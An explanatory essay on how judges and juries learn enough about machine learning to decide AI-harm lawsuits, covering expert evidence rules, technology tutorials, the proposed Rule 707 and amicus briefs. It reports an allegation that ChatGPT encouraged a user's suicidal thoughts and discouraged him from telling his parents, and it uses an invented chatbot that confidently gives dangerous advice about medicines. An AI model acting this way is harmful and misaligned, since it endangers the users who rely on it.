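# How courts learn enough about machine learning to decide cases about AI harm

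## What a court has to understand in an AI-harm case

An AI-harm case is a lawsuit over an injury in which an AI system played a part. Because the system has no legal personality, the injured person has to sue a person or company and show that this defendant is liable, usually under rules older than the technology. Most of the judges and jurors who decide these cases have no technical training. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes a pending California case, *Raine v OpenAI*. The claimants allege that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, informed him about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Both accounts could be true. To decide what follows from them, a court has to know how much of a chatbot's behaviour a company chooses and how much it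 only discovers.

In a simpler, invented example, a company that sells food supplements puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a language model that the company rents from a large AI developer. A customer asks whether she can take ginkgo tablets with her blood thinner. The chatbot replies, incorrectly, that the combination is safe. She takes both, suffers a serious bleed and sues both companies.

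### How a model is made, and by whom

Developers build a machine learning (ML) system by adjusting its numbers to fit data, rather than by writing out its rules as programmers do for ordinary software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides this process into six stages, and different firms may carry out different stages.

To build a model, the developer first gathers an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, then removes duplicates and filters out unwanted material. If the collection holds thousands of shop pages praising ginkgo and only a few pharmacologists' warnings, the model may learn the sales claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that data choices greatly affect what a model can do and tends to do, but it treats tracing a behaviour back to particular training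 examples as a research problem, so the customer may not be able to identify the web page that led to her harm.

The next stage is pre-training. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, at a cost few firms can afford. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently, but nothing so far has trained it to be cautious about medicines.

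Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller scale. The developer may show the model good answers to copy, or have people rate its answers and then adjust the weights to make the better-rated kinds more likely. If the raters like warm, confident replies, the model will tend to give them, even where a pharmacist would hesitate. That would be a small instance of misalignment, which means a system pursuing or favouring outcomes its developer or user did not intend. The supplement company might also fine-tune the model on its own product leaflets, in which case both firms would have helped shape the weights.

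The supplement company then turns the model into a product. It writes standing instructions that accompany every customer's question, connects the model to tools such as a product catalogue, and decides whether to add a filter against dangerous replies. Lawyers can easily miss this layer. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. In the ginkgo case, the problem may come from the company's own instructions, such as an instruction to be positive about the products, or the lack of an instruction to refer questions about medicines to a pharmacist.

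Both firms should test before release. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter for US federal judges, explains that engineers hold back some data for testing, and that a model looks better than it is if the test material has leaked into its training. Even without a leak, test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer may have tested medical questions but none about supplements, and the supplement company may have tried only twenty friendly questions.

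When the customer types her question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of the reply. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the reply, and repeats the process. The operator can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At ordinary settings, a second customer who types the same words may get a proper warning even if the first did not.

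The firms keep changing the product after release. They may retrain the weights, rewrite the instructions or swap the filter, so the chatbot an expert examines a year later may differ from the one that gave the disputed answer. Some AI systems also learn while in use, but Baker and Hobart note that others learn only during training or when people retrain them. A court has to find out which kind it is dealing with, although people often assume that every system teaches itself.

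### From the elements of a claim to technical questions

In an ordinary injury claim, the claimant must prove four elements, each as more likely true than not. In negligence, the second element is breach, meaning careless conduct. In product liability, the claimant proves a defect in the product instead, and how careful the maker was matters less.

| Element | What it means | Technical question in the ginkgo case |
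|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed this person care | Which firm could foresee questions about medicines, and which could have prevented a bad answer? |
| Breach or defect | The defendant was careless, or the product was not as safe as the law requires | What data, tests, instructions and filters did each firm use, and how often does the chatbot give this answer? |
| Causation | The breach or defect brought about the injury | Would the chatbot have answered differently with better precautions, and would the customer then have acted differently? |
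| Damage | The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises | Almost none: this is a question for doctors |

Duty is a legal question, but the answer depends on who controlled what. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law-reform body for England and Wales, points out that the business closest to the injured person in an AI supply chain may have had little say over the model's design, while a firm that prepared training data and never dealt with her may have had a great deal of influence.

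*Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales* (July 2026), by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, examines the elements of liability. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, and it does not bind courts. According to Mandagere's summary, they think a model developer may owe a duty of care when a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm to people. They expect courts deciding whether a developer breached that duty to concentrate on the data that went into the system and on tests of its output. They also accept that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it hard to predict how the system failed.

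A defendant does not necessarily win by showing that nobody knows why the model answered as it did. The Law Commission imagines a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons no one can discover. Under negligence law, that kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the mechanism need not be, and a very small risk can be enough. The robot's makers might still escape liability by showing that they had taken all reasonable precautions. Likewise, a court can decide without looking inside the model whether bad advice about medicines was foreseeable.

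Causation demands more. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and with a system that answers partly at random, the reply to that question is a frequency. Suppose an expert puts the ginkgo question to the original chatbot 1,000 times and gets the dangerous answer 300 times. The expert then adds the missing instruction about pharmacists and tries again. If the count falls to 3, the instruction would have prevented about 99% of the dangerous answers, and the customer has a strong case on this point. If it falls only to 200, the instruction would have prevented a third of them, which is short of "more likely than not". (The sum assumes that the instruction never turns a safe answer into a dangerous one.)

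The taskforce expects experts to re-run prompts and vary the scenario, and considers the difficulty no more severe than in cases without AI, the law firm Mills & Reeve reports. That is reasonable for a single question and answer, provided the firms involved have kept the model version, the instructions and the conversation. It is harder to accept if they have kept none of these, or if the harm grew out of months of conversation with one person, because no expert can re-run that person's side of the exchange. The taskforce itself warned in its report of possible "liability gaps" over proof of causation, according to the Law Gazette.

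### Who decides what, and when

In the United States, a jury usually decides the disputed facts of an injury claim and the judge decides the law. In England, a judge sitting alone nearly always does both. Appeal judges review the result, mostly for errors of law, and seldom hear new evidence. How much any of them needs to know about machine learning changes as the case proceeds.

A defendant's first chance to end an American case is a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. This stage requires the least technical knowledge, but it still requires some. A judge deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product, for instance, will already have some idea of what a chatbot is, and no witness will have had a chance to correct it.

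A judge needs some technical understanding to manage discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Outsiders know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test the most advanced models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, so the customer's lawyers depend on what the judge orders the firms to disclose. An order for all the training data could be very expensive to carry out and give the lawyers nothing useful. The chatbot's standing instructions, temperature setting, test results and exact model version might settle the case, but only if somebody knows to request them before the firms overwrite them.

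The judge then rules on admissibility, which means deciding whether the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, may consider an expert's evidence. The rules for this vary by country. The judge has to notice, for example, if an expert ran the 1,000 trials on a newer version of the model. At trial, the jury or the judge sitting alone must choose between experts who disagree. Baker and Hobart add the job of explaining the technology in plain-language instructions for jurors.

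Appeal courts need less technical detail than trial courts, but their mistakes can do more harm. A trial judge's misunderstanding may affect only one case, while an appeal court's description of how language models work can guide other courts for years. Baker and Hobart doubt that precedent about particular AI applications will keep its value, because the same tool's accuracy may vary over time. They also think judges need to know good questions to ask but don't need to become coders. That standard is sensible but incomplete, because a judge who asks for the error rate must also be able to tell a good answer from an evasive one.

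### Case facts and general facts

Courts learn facts in two ways, and AI cases use both. The first is for facts that concern only the parties. The legal scholar Kenneth Davis, whose work the official committee notes to the US federal *Rules of Evidence* follow closely, described these as "who did what, where, when, how, and with what motive or intent". Whether the supplement company told its chatbot to praise ginkgo is one such fact. The customer must prove it with evidence, the company may cross-examine her witnesses, and in a jury trial the jury decides. A judge may accept such a fact without proof only if nobody could reasonably dispute it.

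Other facts, which lawyers call "legislative" facts, are general, and judges use them to work out what the law should be. For example, a judge deciding what the law should expect of every firm that runs a chatbot may need to know whether filters can catch most dangerous medical advice. The restrictions largely don't apply to these facts, so the judge may search for information independently and rely on beliefs that are open to dispute. In the committee's example, a judge may rule from general knowledge that radar evidence of speed is admissible, but explaining to the jury how radar works and how accurate it is would be a very different matter.

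Judges have this freedom because judge-made law could hardly develop if they had to prove every assumption about society. But it also gives less protection against mistakes about a technology that few judges know well. A wrong belief about ML can pass from a brief, an article or an earlier judgment into a ruling without any expert having answered questions about it. Some issues also don't fit neatly into either kind of fact. For example, whether a model holds copies of its training texts sounds like a general fact, but the answer may depend on the model and text in dispute.

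### Why machine learning is harder than ordinary software

When a conventional program miscalculates a dose, an expert can in principle read the source code and show the court the faulty line, which contains the rule the program followed. Running the program again with the same input will normally repeat the error. Someone can then fix the line and show that the error is gone.

The ginkgo chatbot has ordinary code too, but that code mainly multiplies and adds the weights, and no line of it is about ginkgo. The rule that produced the answer, if it can be called a rule, is spread across an immense set of numbers that no person wrote. Researchers have methods for finding which factors changed an output. Baker and Hobart expect these methods to improve, but they caution that an explanation in the form of equations may mean little to the people who need it. So experts mostly have to study the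 chatbot from outside, by trying inputs and counting outputs.

The counting is necessary because identical questions can get different answers. Random sampling causes some of this variation, but answers can still vary when the operator turns the randomness off by setting the temperature to zero. In a test by the company Thinking Machines, recounted in tianpan.co's *Temperature zero is not determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the effect mainly to the number of requests a server handles together. That number changes the order in which the chips add up figures, which changes the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change which word the model chooses. The company also showed how to prevent this, so a defendant who tells a court that its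 system is inherently unrepeatable may have chosen to run it that way.

A single replay of the customer's question therefore proves little for either side. A chatbot that gives a perfect warning in the courtroom may still have given the dangerous answer at home. Jurors used to asking whether a machine works or is broken must instead ask how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers and what rate a careful company would have accepted.

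Five views compete over how courts should get this understanding.

- The parties should supply it, because each has every reason to hire good experts, to cross-examine the other side's, and to explain the technology to the judge in a tutorial before the important rulings.
- Courts should also listen to outsiders, through amicus briefs (written arguments from people who are not parties) and through judges' own reading.
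- Judges should have neutral help, from an expert the court appoints, an adviser who explains the technology in private, or a special master who carries out a defined task such as supervising disclosure.
- The judges themselves should be the experts, by training or because the cases go to specialist courts.
- Lawmakers and courts should change what the claimant has to prove, so that the result depends less on anyone's grasp of how the model works.

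## The case for leaving it to the parties: experts, cross-examination and tutorials

American courts already leave most of the teaching to the parties. In the ginkgo case, the customer's lawyers would hire an expert to test the chatbot. The supplement company and the developer would each hire experts to look for faults in those tests, and probably to blame the other's part of the product. The jury would hear all of the experts, and opposing lawyers would cross-examine each one.

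The argument for this arrangement is mostly about incentives. A company that may have to pay damages will certainly ask whether the customer's expert tested the right version of a model, a question that may never occur to a busy judge. The company also employs engineers who know how such tests go wrong. The customer's lawyers have just as much reason to look for flaws in the company's own safety tests. This works even if neither side is fair-minded, as long as each wants to win and can see the other's evidence.

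Party experts also teach the judge on the record. The other side can answer their claims, and appeal judges can later read their testimony. If a judge picks up a wrong idea about language models from a magazine article, the parties can't object because they don't know about it.

### What an expert has to show

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. Its modern form comes from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two children with birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. More than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had not found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied instead on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded this evidence under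 a 1923 test that required a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field.

The Supreme Court held that the Rules of Evidence had replaced the old test. Trial judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid and whether it bore on the dispute. The Court suggested some things to consider: whether anyone can test the theory and has done so, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. No single factor decides the matter. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to engineers and other experts who are not scientists, so it covers people who test software. (The families gained little. An appeal court applied the new test in 1995 and excluded their experts again.)

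*Daubert* still left a great deal to the parties. The Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury as the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". But the judge must first decide whether the evidence is admissible, and Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, did not think the rule required judges to become "amateur scientists". One reply is that the judge can rely mostly on the parties here too. The company files a motion objecting to the customer's expert, the customer answers it, and the judge can hold a hearing and question the expert directly.

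Congress and the courts have since written the requirements into the rule, most recently in an amendment that took effect in December 2023. The side offering an expert must now show the judge that it is more likely than not that the testimony meets all four requirements. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule was amended because many courts had been treating the requirements as matters of weight, which means leaving the jury to decide how much a flaw should count. The Supreme Court had already adopted the "more likely than not" standard for questions of admissibility in 1987, and the amendment added it to the text of the rule so that judges would not overlook it.

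The customer's expert counted 300 dangerous answers in 1,000 runs of the original chatbot and 3 after adding the instruction about pharmacists. Before considering the four requirements, the judge must find that the expert is qualified. A pharmacologist can identify the dangerous answers but may know nothing about running a language model, so the customer may need two experts.

The testimony must first help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. The counts help because both breach and causation depend on them. General testimony that chatbots are unreliable would not help much.

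Next, the expert needs sufficient facts or data, including enough test runs. If 300 of 1,000 runs produce dangerous replies, the chatbot's true rate probably lies between about 27% and 33%. If three of ten runs do, the observed rate is still 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. (Both ranges are 95% confidence intervals and assume independent runs.) A large sample doesn't correct for testing the chatbot under the wrong conditions, so the expert also needs the model version, standing instructions, temperature and earlier messages that produced the disputed reply.

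The rule then requires reliable principles and methods, including a reliable way to decide which of the 1,000 replies are dangerous. Two pharmacists could read them without knowing which set-up produced which reply, and the expert could report how often they disagreed. Many testers would use another language model instead, and its error rate could matter a lot. If the grading model flags every dangerous reply but also 5% of the safe ones, it will count about 335 dangerous replies without the new instruction and 53 with it. The instruction will seem to prevent 84% of dangerous replies when it actually prevents 99%. This error hurts the side that hired the expert, so the companies' lawyers would have no reason to mention it.

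Finally, the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the methods to the facts of the case. An expert who tested only a newer version of the chatbot may have used a good method on the wrong version. Before 2023, some judges would have treated this as a weakness for the companies to bring out in cross-examination. Under the amended rule, the judge must decide whether the results probably carry over to the version in the case. If the judge finds that they do, the jury can weigh any remaining doubts.

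Strict screening of experts hurts the customer more than the company. She has to prove causation, so if the judge excludes her only expert on that point, her claim will usually fail before a jury hears it. A company that loses its expert can still argue that she hasn't proved enough. The federal rules also don't apply in state courts, which have their own rules on experts, although many states have modelled theirs on the federal ones. *Raine v OpenAI*, for example, is in a California state court.

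### Teaching the judge before the ruling

Experts write their reports for readers who already know roughly what a model is. Judges in patent cases have long used technology tutorials to get that background, usually before ruling on what a patent's words mean.

Either the judge or the parties can initiate a tutorial. The parties may prepare one joint presentation if they agree on the basics. Otherwise each side gives its own, through lawyers, outside experts or the company's engineers, and the judge interrupts with questions. Some judges have a court reporter transcribe the session. Others keep it off the record and forbid the parties to quote from it later, hoping that people will speak more freely.

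A tutorial usually doesn't count as evidence. The speakers normally take no oath and face no cross-examination, the judge has not checked their methods under Rule 702, and the jury is absent. If the jury needs to know something from the tutorial, a witness has to explain it again at trial. But the judge will still remember the tutorial, so it has the most influence on general, "legislative" facts, where a mistake is hardest to correct.

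The best-known tutorial was on climate science. In *California v BP*, San Francisco and Oakland sued five oil companies to make them pay for defences against rising seas. Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ordered a two-part tutorial for 21 March 2018. Each side had an hour for the history of climate science and another for the best current science. He sent questions in advance, including what caused the ice ages and why carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation when oxygen and nitrogen do not.

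The cities brought scientists, among them Myles Allen of Oxford. Chevron sent a lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, who worked largely from the United Nations climate panel's reports and told Judge Alsup that Chevron accepted the panel's conclusions. The other four companies said nothing, and Alsup gave them two weeks to say whether they disagreed with anything Boutrous had said.

The party method worked well here. Alsup got a public concession from a company with a strong motive to dispute the science, and he stopped the other defendants from saving their objections for later. But the case was easy, because the United Nations panel had already spent decades sorting the good evidence from the bad. No comparable body has studied the supplement company's chatbot. The lesson also did not decide the case. In June 2018 Alsup accepted the science but dismissed the suit, holding that global warming was a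 problem for the other branches of government. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2020 over a separate question, whether the case belonged in federal court.

Alsup held another tutorial in *Bartz v Anthropic*, in which authors sued over the use of their books to train Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The Daily Journal's *Authors v Anthropic judge gets tutorial on AI training in copyright battle* reports that the company thanked him for ordering it, and that on 30 January 2025 lawyers for both sides gave a 45-minute presentation on how Anthropic breaks text into fragments and trains the model on them. The accounts of what they said aloud come from reporters and the lawyers themselves, not from a transcript.

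The authors' slides are in the court's files, however, and they read more like an opening speech than a lesson. *Technology Tutorial* (Nelson, 2025) begins with the allegation that Anthropic used copyrighted books without permission. The next slide has the slogan "A.I. is really H.I.", for "Human Imitation". The slides then explain that a model comes from data and computing power, which is probably where an engineer teaching a class would have started.

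In his ruling that June, Alsup assumed the authors were right that the trained models kept compressed copies of their books, but still held that training on the books was lawful. He didn't have to decide which side had described the model correctly, because the authors' objection to the training failed either way. Judges can often avoid a technical dispute like this, and it is sensible to do so when the law allows it.

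The rivalry is clearer in the consolidated copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, where the parties themselves put a tutorial on the agenda in their *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement* (2025). On 26 June 2025 a group of newspapers and authors explained to Judge Sidney Stein how ChatGPT was built, and OpenAI gave its own explanation a couple of hours later. Soni (2025) reported in *Dueling AI Demos From OpenAI, News Groups* that OpenAI's explanations differed on key details. The newspapers and authors stressed how much the models depend on high-quality writing and how far they can replace it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Copyright Plaintiffs Demo AI Technology for NY Judge* (2025). OpenAI insisted that its models do not store data but internalise statistical relationships.

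In *Order*, Stein (2025) also scheduled legal argument on OpenAI's objection to a data preservation order for the end of the tutorial. Law360 reported that he then refused to overturn the requirement to keep ChatGPT logs. Holding the argument right after the tutorial means the judge still remembers the lesson, but it also gives each side a reason to slant the lesson in favour of its own position.

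By September 2026 the same cases had reached *Daubert* challenges to the experts and requests for the judge to decide issues without a trial. The rival accounts should face a proper test at this stage. *Judge Stein issues stipulated sealing order as briefing for summary judgment commences* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) describes an agreed procedure, which Stein approved, for sealing confidential parts of the briefs. Outsiders may therefore not see all of the test, and the openness of the party method mainly benefits the people in the case.

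### When there is no expert to question

Cross-examination needs a witness who can explain the evidence. Suppose the supplement company runs 1,000 of its chatbot's replies through an AI grading tool, which rates 998 of them safe, and then has an office assistant present the printout. The assistant can confirm running the tool, but nobody in the courtroom can explain how it decides what is safe, and Rule 702, which covers expert testimony, doesn't clearly apply.

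The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), a group of judges and lawyers who draft changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It would not cover everything a chatbot produces. The customer could still show the jury the chatbot's reply about ginkgo, because she would be using it to prove what the chatbot told her, not that ginkgo is safe.

The committee published its text in August 2025 and substantially rewrote it the following May.

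| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person | The same, but only if it is a product of artificial intelligence |
| Standard | The four requirements of Rule 702, by cross-reference | The same four requirements, written out |
| Need for an expert | Not specified | Ordinarily yes, to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
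| Warning to the other side | Not in the rule | Reasonable notice |
| Exception | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

Public comment explains most of the changes. The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Judge Furman, the committee's chair, classified only three of the 59 comments that arrived before the deadline as unqualified support. Another 27 backed the rule with revisions, and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad because it might cover faxes and emails.

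The harder disagreement was over what the rule would encourage. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported it as a way to stop parties using AI to get round the safeguards for human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Parties may well read a rule that sets out how to use AI evidence without an expert as permission to try. The redraft answers much of this worry by presuming that an expert is necessary. The committee considered a stricter version that would also have required the expert to appear at trial, but preferred to leave some room for systems with a strong record in independent tests.

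People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. At the May 2026 meeting, the Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the department would prefer to have no Rule 707 and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a tool that only copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who knows whom. Because the second tool does an analyst's work, Owens wanted courts to be able to require an expert to vouch for its findings.

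The redraft's explanatory note would be useful even if the rule never took effect, because it lists questions that a judge could put to any expert who relies on AI. Was the training data representative of the people in the case? Did anyone validate the system under similar conditions? Can someone reproduce the output? Have independent evaluators examined the system, and can the other side get access to it? Under the note, judges should usually exclude evidence from a system if nobody can explain how it reached its result, unless an expert shows how the system was trained and studies establish a low error rate. Whether a court admits evidence from a large language model would probably depend mostly on this exception.

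The note is less reliable on the technology itself. It attributes unexplained results to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself", wording the committee drafted after holding two symposia on AI. A typical language model does not program itself, because its developers' training procedure sets the weights.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment, and planned to put it to technical experts and practising lawyers at a symposium in October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, proposed that the symposium also cover whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Under the redraft, a party offering AI output would ordinarily need an expert to persuade the judge to admit it, but could then show the jury the output without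 calling the expert. The note suggests warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it, but a warning is a weak substitute for cross-examining an expert.

The committee's meeting was set for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the rulemaking as stuck, with lawyers and judges protesting. Rule 707 is not in force and would need another round of public comment before it could take effect. Bloomberg Law calculated in May, in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and models will have changed a great deal by then. For now, judges must handle the grading tool's printout under rules written for other things.

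### Money, hired experts and rival accounts

A large developer can pay several experts and give each of them months of access to the model. The ginkgo customer depends on a law firm that pays the costs in advance and may recover them only if she wins. Claimants can share costs by combining their cases, as the newspapers and authors have done against OpenAI, but that doesn't help somebody with an unusual injury.

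The imbalance matters more for some questions than for others. Asking a commercial model 1,000 short questions costs a few dollars in usage fees, though paying people to design the test and grade the replies costs more. Finding out why the model learned to recommend ginkgo might take the training data, a lot of computing power and the developer's cooperation. A judge can therefore reduce the imbalance by focusing on what the chatbot did, and by ordering the companies to preserve the old version and let the customer's expert use it.

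A party with enough money can also test selectively, and cross-examination can easily miss it. Federal procedure generally protects from disclosure the work of experts whom a party consults but doesn't call as witnesses. A rich defendant could have consultants try fifty ways of testing its chatbot, then hire a witness to carry out the one that made it look safest. The witness could answer every question honestly and still leave the jury with a false impression. Requiring both sides to agree on the test questions before anyone runs them would guard against this better than cross-examination does.

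Experts may also unintentionally favour whoever hired them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, and the difference was larger on the scale that left more room for personal judgement. These were not AI experts, but the last finding probably applies to them too. Counting a chatbot's replies under an agreed procedure should leave less room to favour one side than giving an opinion on whether the chatbot was "reasonably safe". In England, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party who pays. That may restrain deliberate advocacy, but it can't do much about a bias the expert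 hasn't noticed.

Learned Hand, later a celebrated American judge, raised the most serious objection in *Historical and Practical Considerations Regarding Expert Testimony* (1901). He asked how jurors could choose between two experts when they needed experts because they lacked the knowledge to judge. Cross-examination can reveal a careless test or an exaggerated claim, but if both experts are careful and confident, it may reveal only which is better at answering questions.

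Sometimes a court can turn such a dispute into a test that both experts run. If one says the chatbot gives dangerous advice 30% of the time and the other says 2%, the judge can have them put the same questions to the same version of the chatbot and explain any difference that remains. The argument in Stein's courtroom is harder to settle this way. "Storing" text and "internalising statistical relationships" could both describe the same set of weights, and no experiment can show which description is right until somebody defines "storing". The experts could, however, measure how often the model reproduces long passages of the newspapers' articles, which may be closer to what the court needs to know. If they still disagree, the judge may want an expert whom neither side chose.

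Even well-matched opponents correct only the mistakes that at least one of them has a reason to correct. The customer and both companies might all find it convenient to describe the chatbot as a search engine that fetched the wrong page. The customer would have a simple story about a faulty product, the supplement company could blame the developer, and the developer could blame the page. Only someone outside the case would have a reason to tell the judge that the description is false.

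## The case for hearing outsiders: amicus briefs and judges' own research

Even if the customer and both companies find it convenient to call the ginkgo chatbot a search engine, a researcher with no stake in the case can file an amicus brief (from *amicus curiae*, Latin for "friend of the court") to explain to the appeal court why it isn't one.

The best argument for reading these briefs is that the ruling will affect people who had no part in the case. Suppose the appeal court decides that a company is liable for anything its chatbot tells customers about medicines. Pharmacies, hospitals and insurers across the court's territory must then follow the rule or switch their chatbots off, even though the judges learned about only one chatbot from the trial. None of them chose the lawyers or the experts in the ginkgo case, and the supplement company might win on an argument that would be disastrous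 for hospitals.

Many people who could fill that gap aren't working for either party. An academic who measures how often language models give bad medical advice may not want to be a hired witness, and if her findings would embarrass both sides, neither will hire her. Larsen (2014), in *The Trouble With Amicus Facts*, quotes Justice Stephen Breyer's view that amicus briefs help make judges "not experts but educated lay persons".

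Hearing from outsiders works better for general facts than for the facts of one case. The academic can describe what published research shows about filters, but she has never seen the supplement company's standing instructions. Developers also disclose little about their newest models, so the people who know those models best often work for a company with an interest in the ruling.

### How a brief gets in, and who paid for it

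In the US federal appeal courts, the federal government and the states may file an amicus brief without asking, but anyone else needs the parties' consent or the court's permission. A request for permission must state the filer's interest and explain why the brief is desirable and relevant, according to the Legal Information Institute's *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*. DRI, an organisation of defence lawyers, noted that the Supreme Court dropped its own requirement for consent or permission in January 2023, and urged the appeal courts to do the same.

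The filers must disclose whether a party or its lawyer wrote any of the brief or paid for it. They must also name anyone else who gave money intended for the brief, but Eid (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, points out that the filer's own members are exempt. An AI developer that wasn't a party to the ginkgo case could therefore help pay for its trade association's brief without being named. It could also have funded a university laboratory for years without being named in the laboratory's brief, as long as the money wasn't meant for the brief.

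The committee that drafts the appellate rules tried to close part of this gap. Its amendment would have made organisations name members who had joined within the past year and given more than $100 towards the brief. The amendment reached the Supreme Court in October 2025, but Dever and Eid (2026) withdrew it the following March, in *Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32*, after senior judges worried that publicity might deter members from contributing. In April the committee voted 5–1 to remove the provision. The remaining proposal would still require organisations to disclose whether a party owns or controls them and, if they are less than a year old, when they were created.

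The amended rule is not in force. U.S. Courts' *Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse and Rep. Henry Johnson, Jr. (21-AP-C)*, the official log of the proposal, records that the judiciary's main rules committee approved it in June 2026 for submission to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body. The Supreme Court must then adopt the rule and send it to Congress by 1 May for it to take effect that December, so December 2027 is the earliest realistic date.

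The withdrawn text in the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) also discouraged briefs that bring the court nothing new. But a brief that offers something new and accurately discloses its funding can still be wrong.

### Facts without a witness

Suppose an industry group tells the appeals court that modern filters catch 99% of dangerous medical advice. If its chief engineer had testified to this at trial, the customer's lawyer could have asked who wrote the test questions and whether any were about supplements, and the judge could have excluded the figure under Rule 702. By the appeal, the trial record is closed. The group files its brief without an oath or a witness, usually within a week of the brief it supports, and the customer's lawyer can reply only in writing.

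Lawyers may not want to rebut a doubtful claim in an amicus brief. Larsen, a law professor at William & Mary, says a rebuttal uses up some of a lawyer's limited word count and may draw the judges' attention to a brief they would otherwise have ignored. Lawyers also can't easily predict which of dozens of claims will matter.

Larsen examined every citation of an amicus brief in Supreme Court opinions from 2008 to 2013, including dissents. She found 606 citations in 417 opinions. In 124 of those citations, about a fifth, a justice relied on the brief for a general fact about the world.

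| What Larsen found about the 124 factual citations | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appeared in an opinion for the Court | 75 | 60% |
| Cited the brief alone, with no study or other source | 76 | 61% |
| Concerned a claim that a party had contested | 35 | 28% |
| Concerned a claim that another amicus had contested | 33 | 27% |
| Helped answer a question the justice had to decide | 97 | 78% |

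Larsen gives the second share as more than two-thirds in her introduction, but her detailed count comes to 61%. The last row depends heavily on judgement, and the most cautious of three readers counted 75 rather than 97. The 50 state supreme courts together made only 56 factual citations in the same period.

Larsen traced the sources and found that some offered little support. Justice Alito supported a point about background checks with a trade group's brief, which gave no source for its claim that 88% of US companies carry them out. Chief Justice Roberts cited a brief for examples of election spending that had backfired. That brief cited a law review article, which cited an email that only the article's author held. A group's name can also mislead. The American College of Pediatricians, a socially conservative campaign group, is easily confused with the much better-known American Academy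 of Pediatrics.

Even a genuine professional body may not represent the views of its whole profession. The American Sociological Association defended an expert's method in a sex discrimination case against Wal-Mart, and prominent scholars replied that he had misused it. A brief filed in the name of computer scientists about whether models store their training data could cause a similar dispute.

Larsen's study shows that the justices often cited no source other than the advocate, and that the parties' failure to challenge a claim was a poor guarantee of its accuracy. It doesn't show how many of the 124 claims were false. Some probably went unchallenged because they were true, and she picked the examples of bad sourcing rather than drawing them at random.

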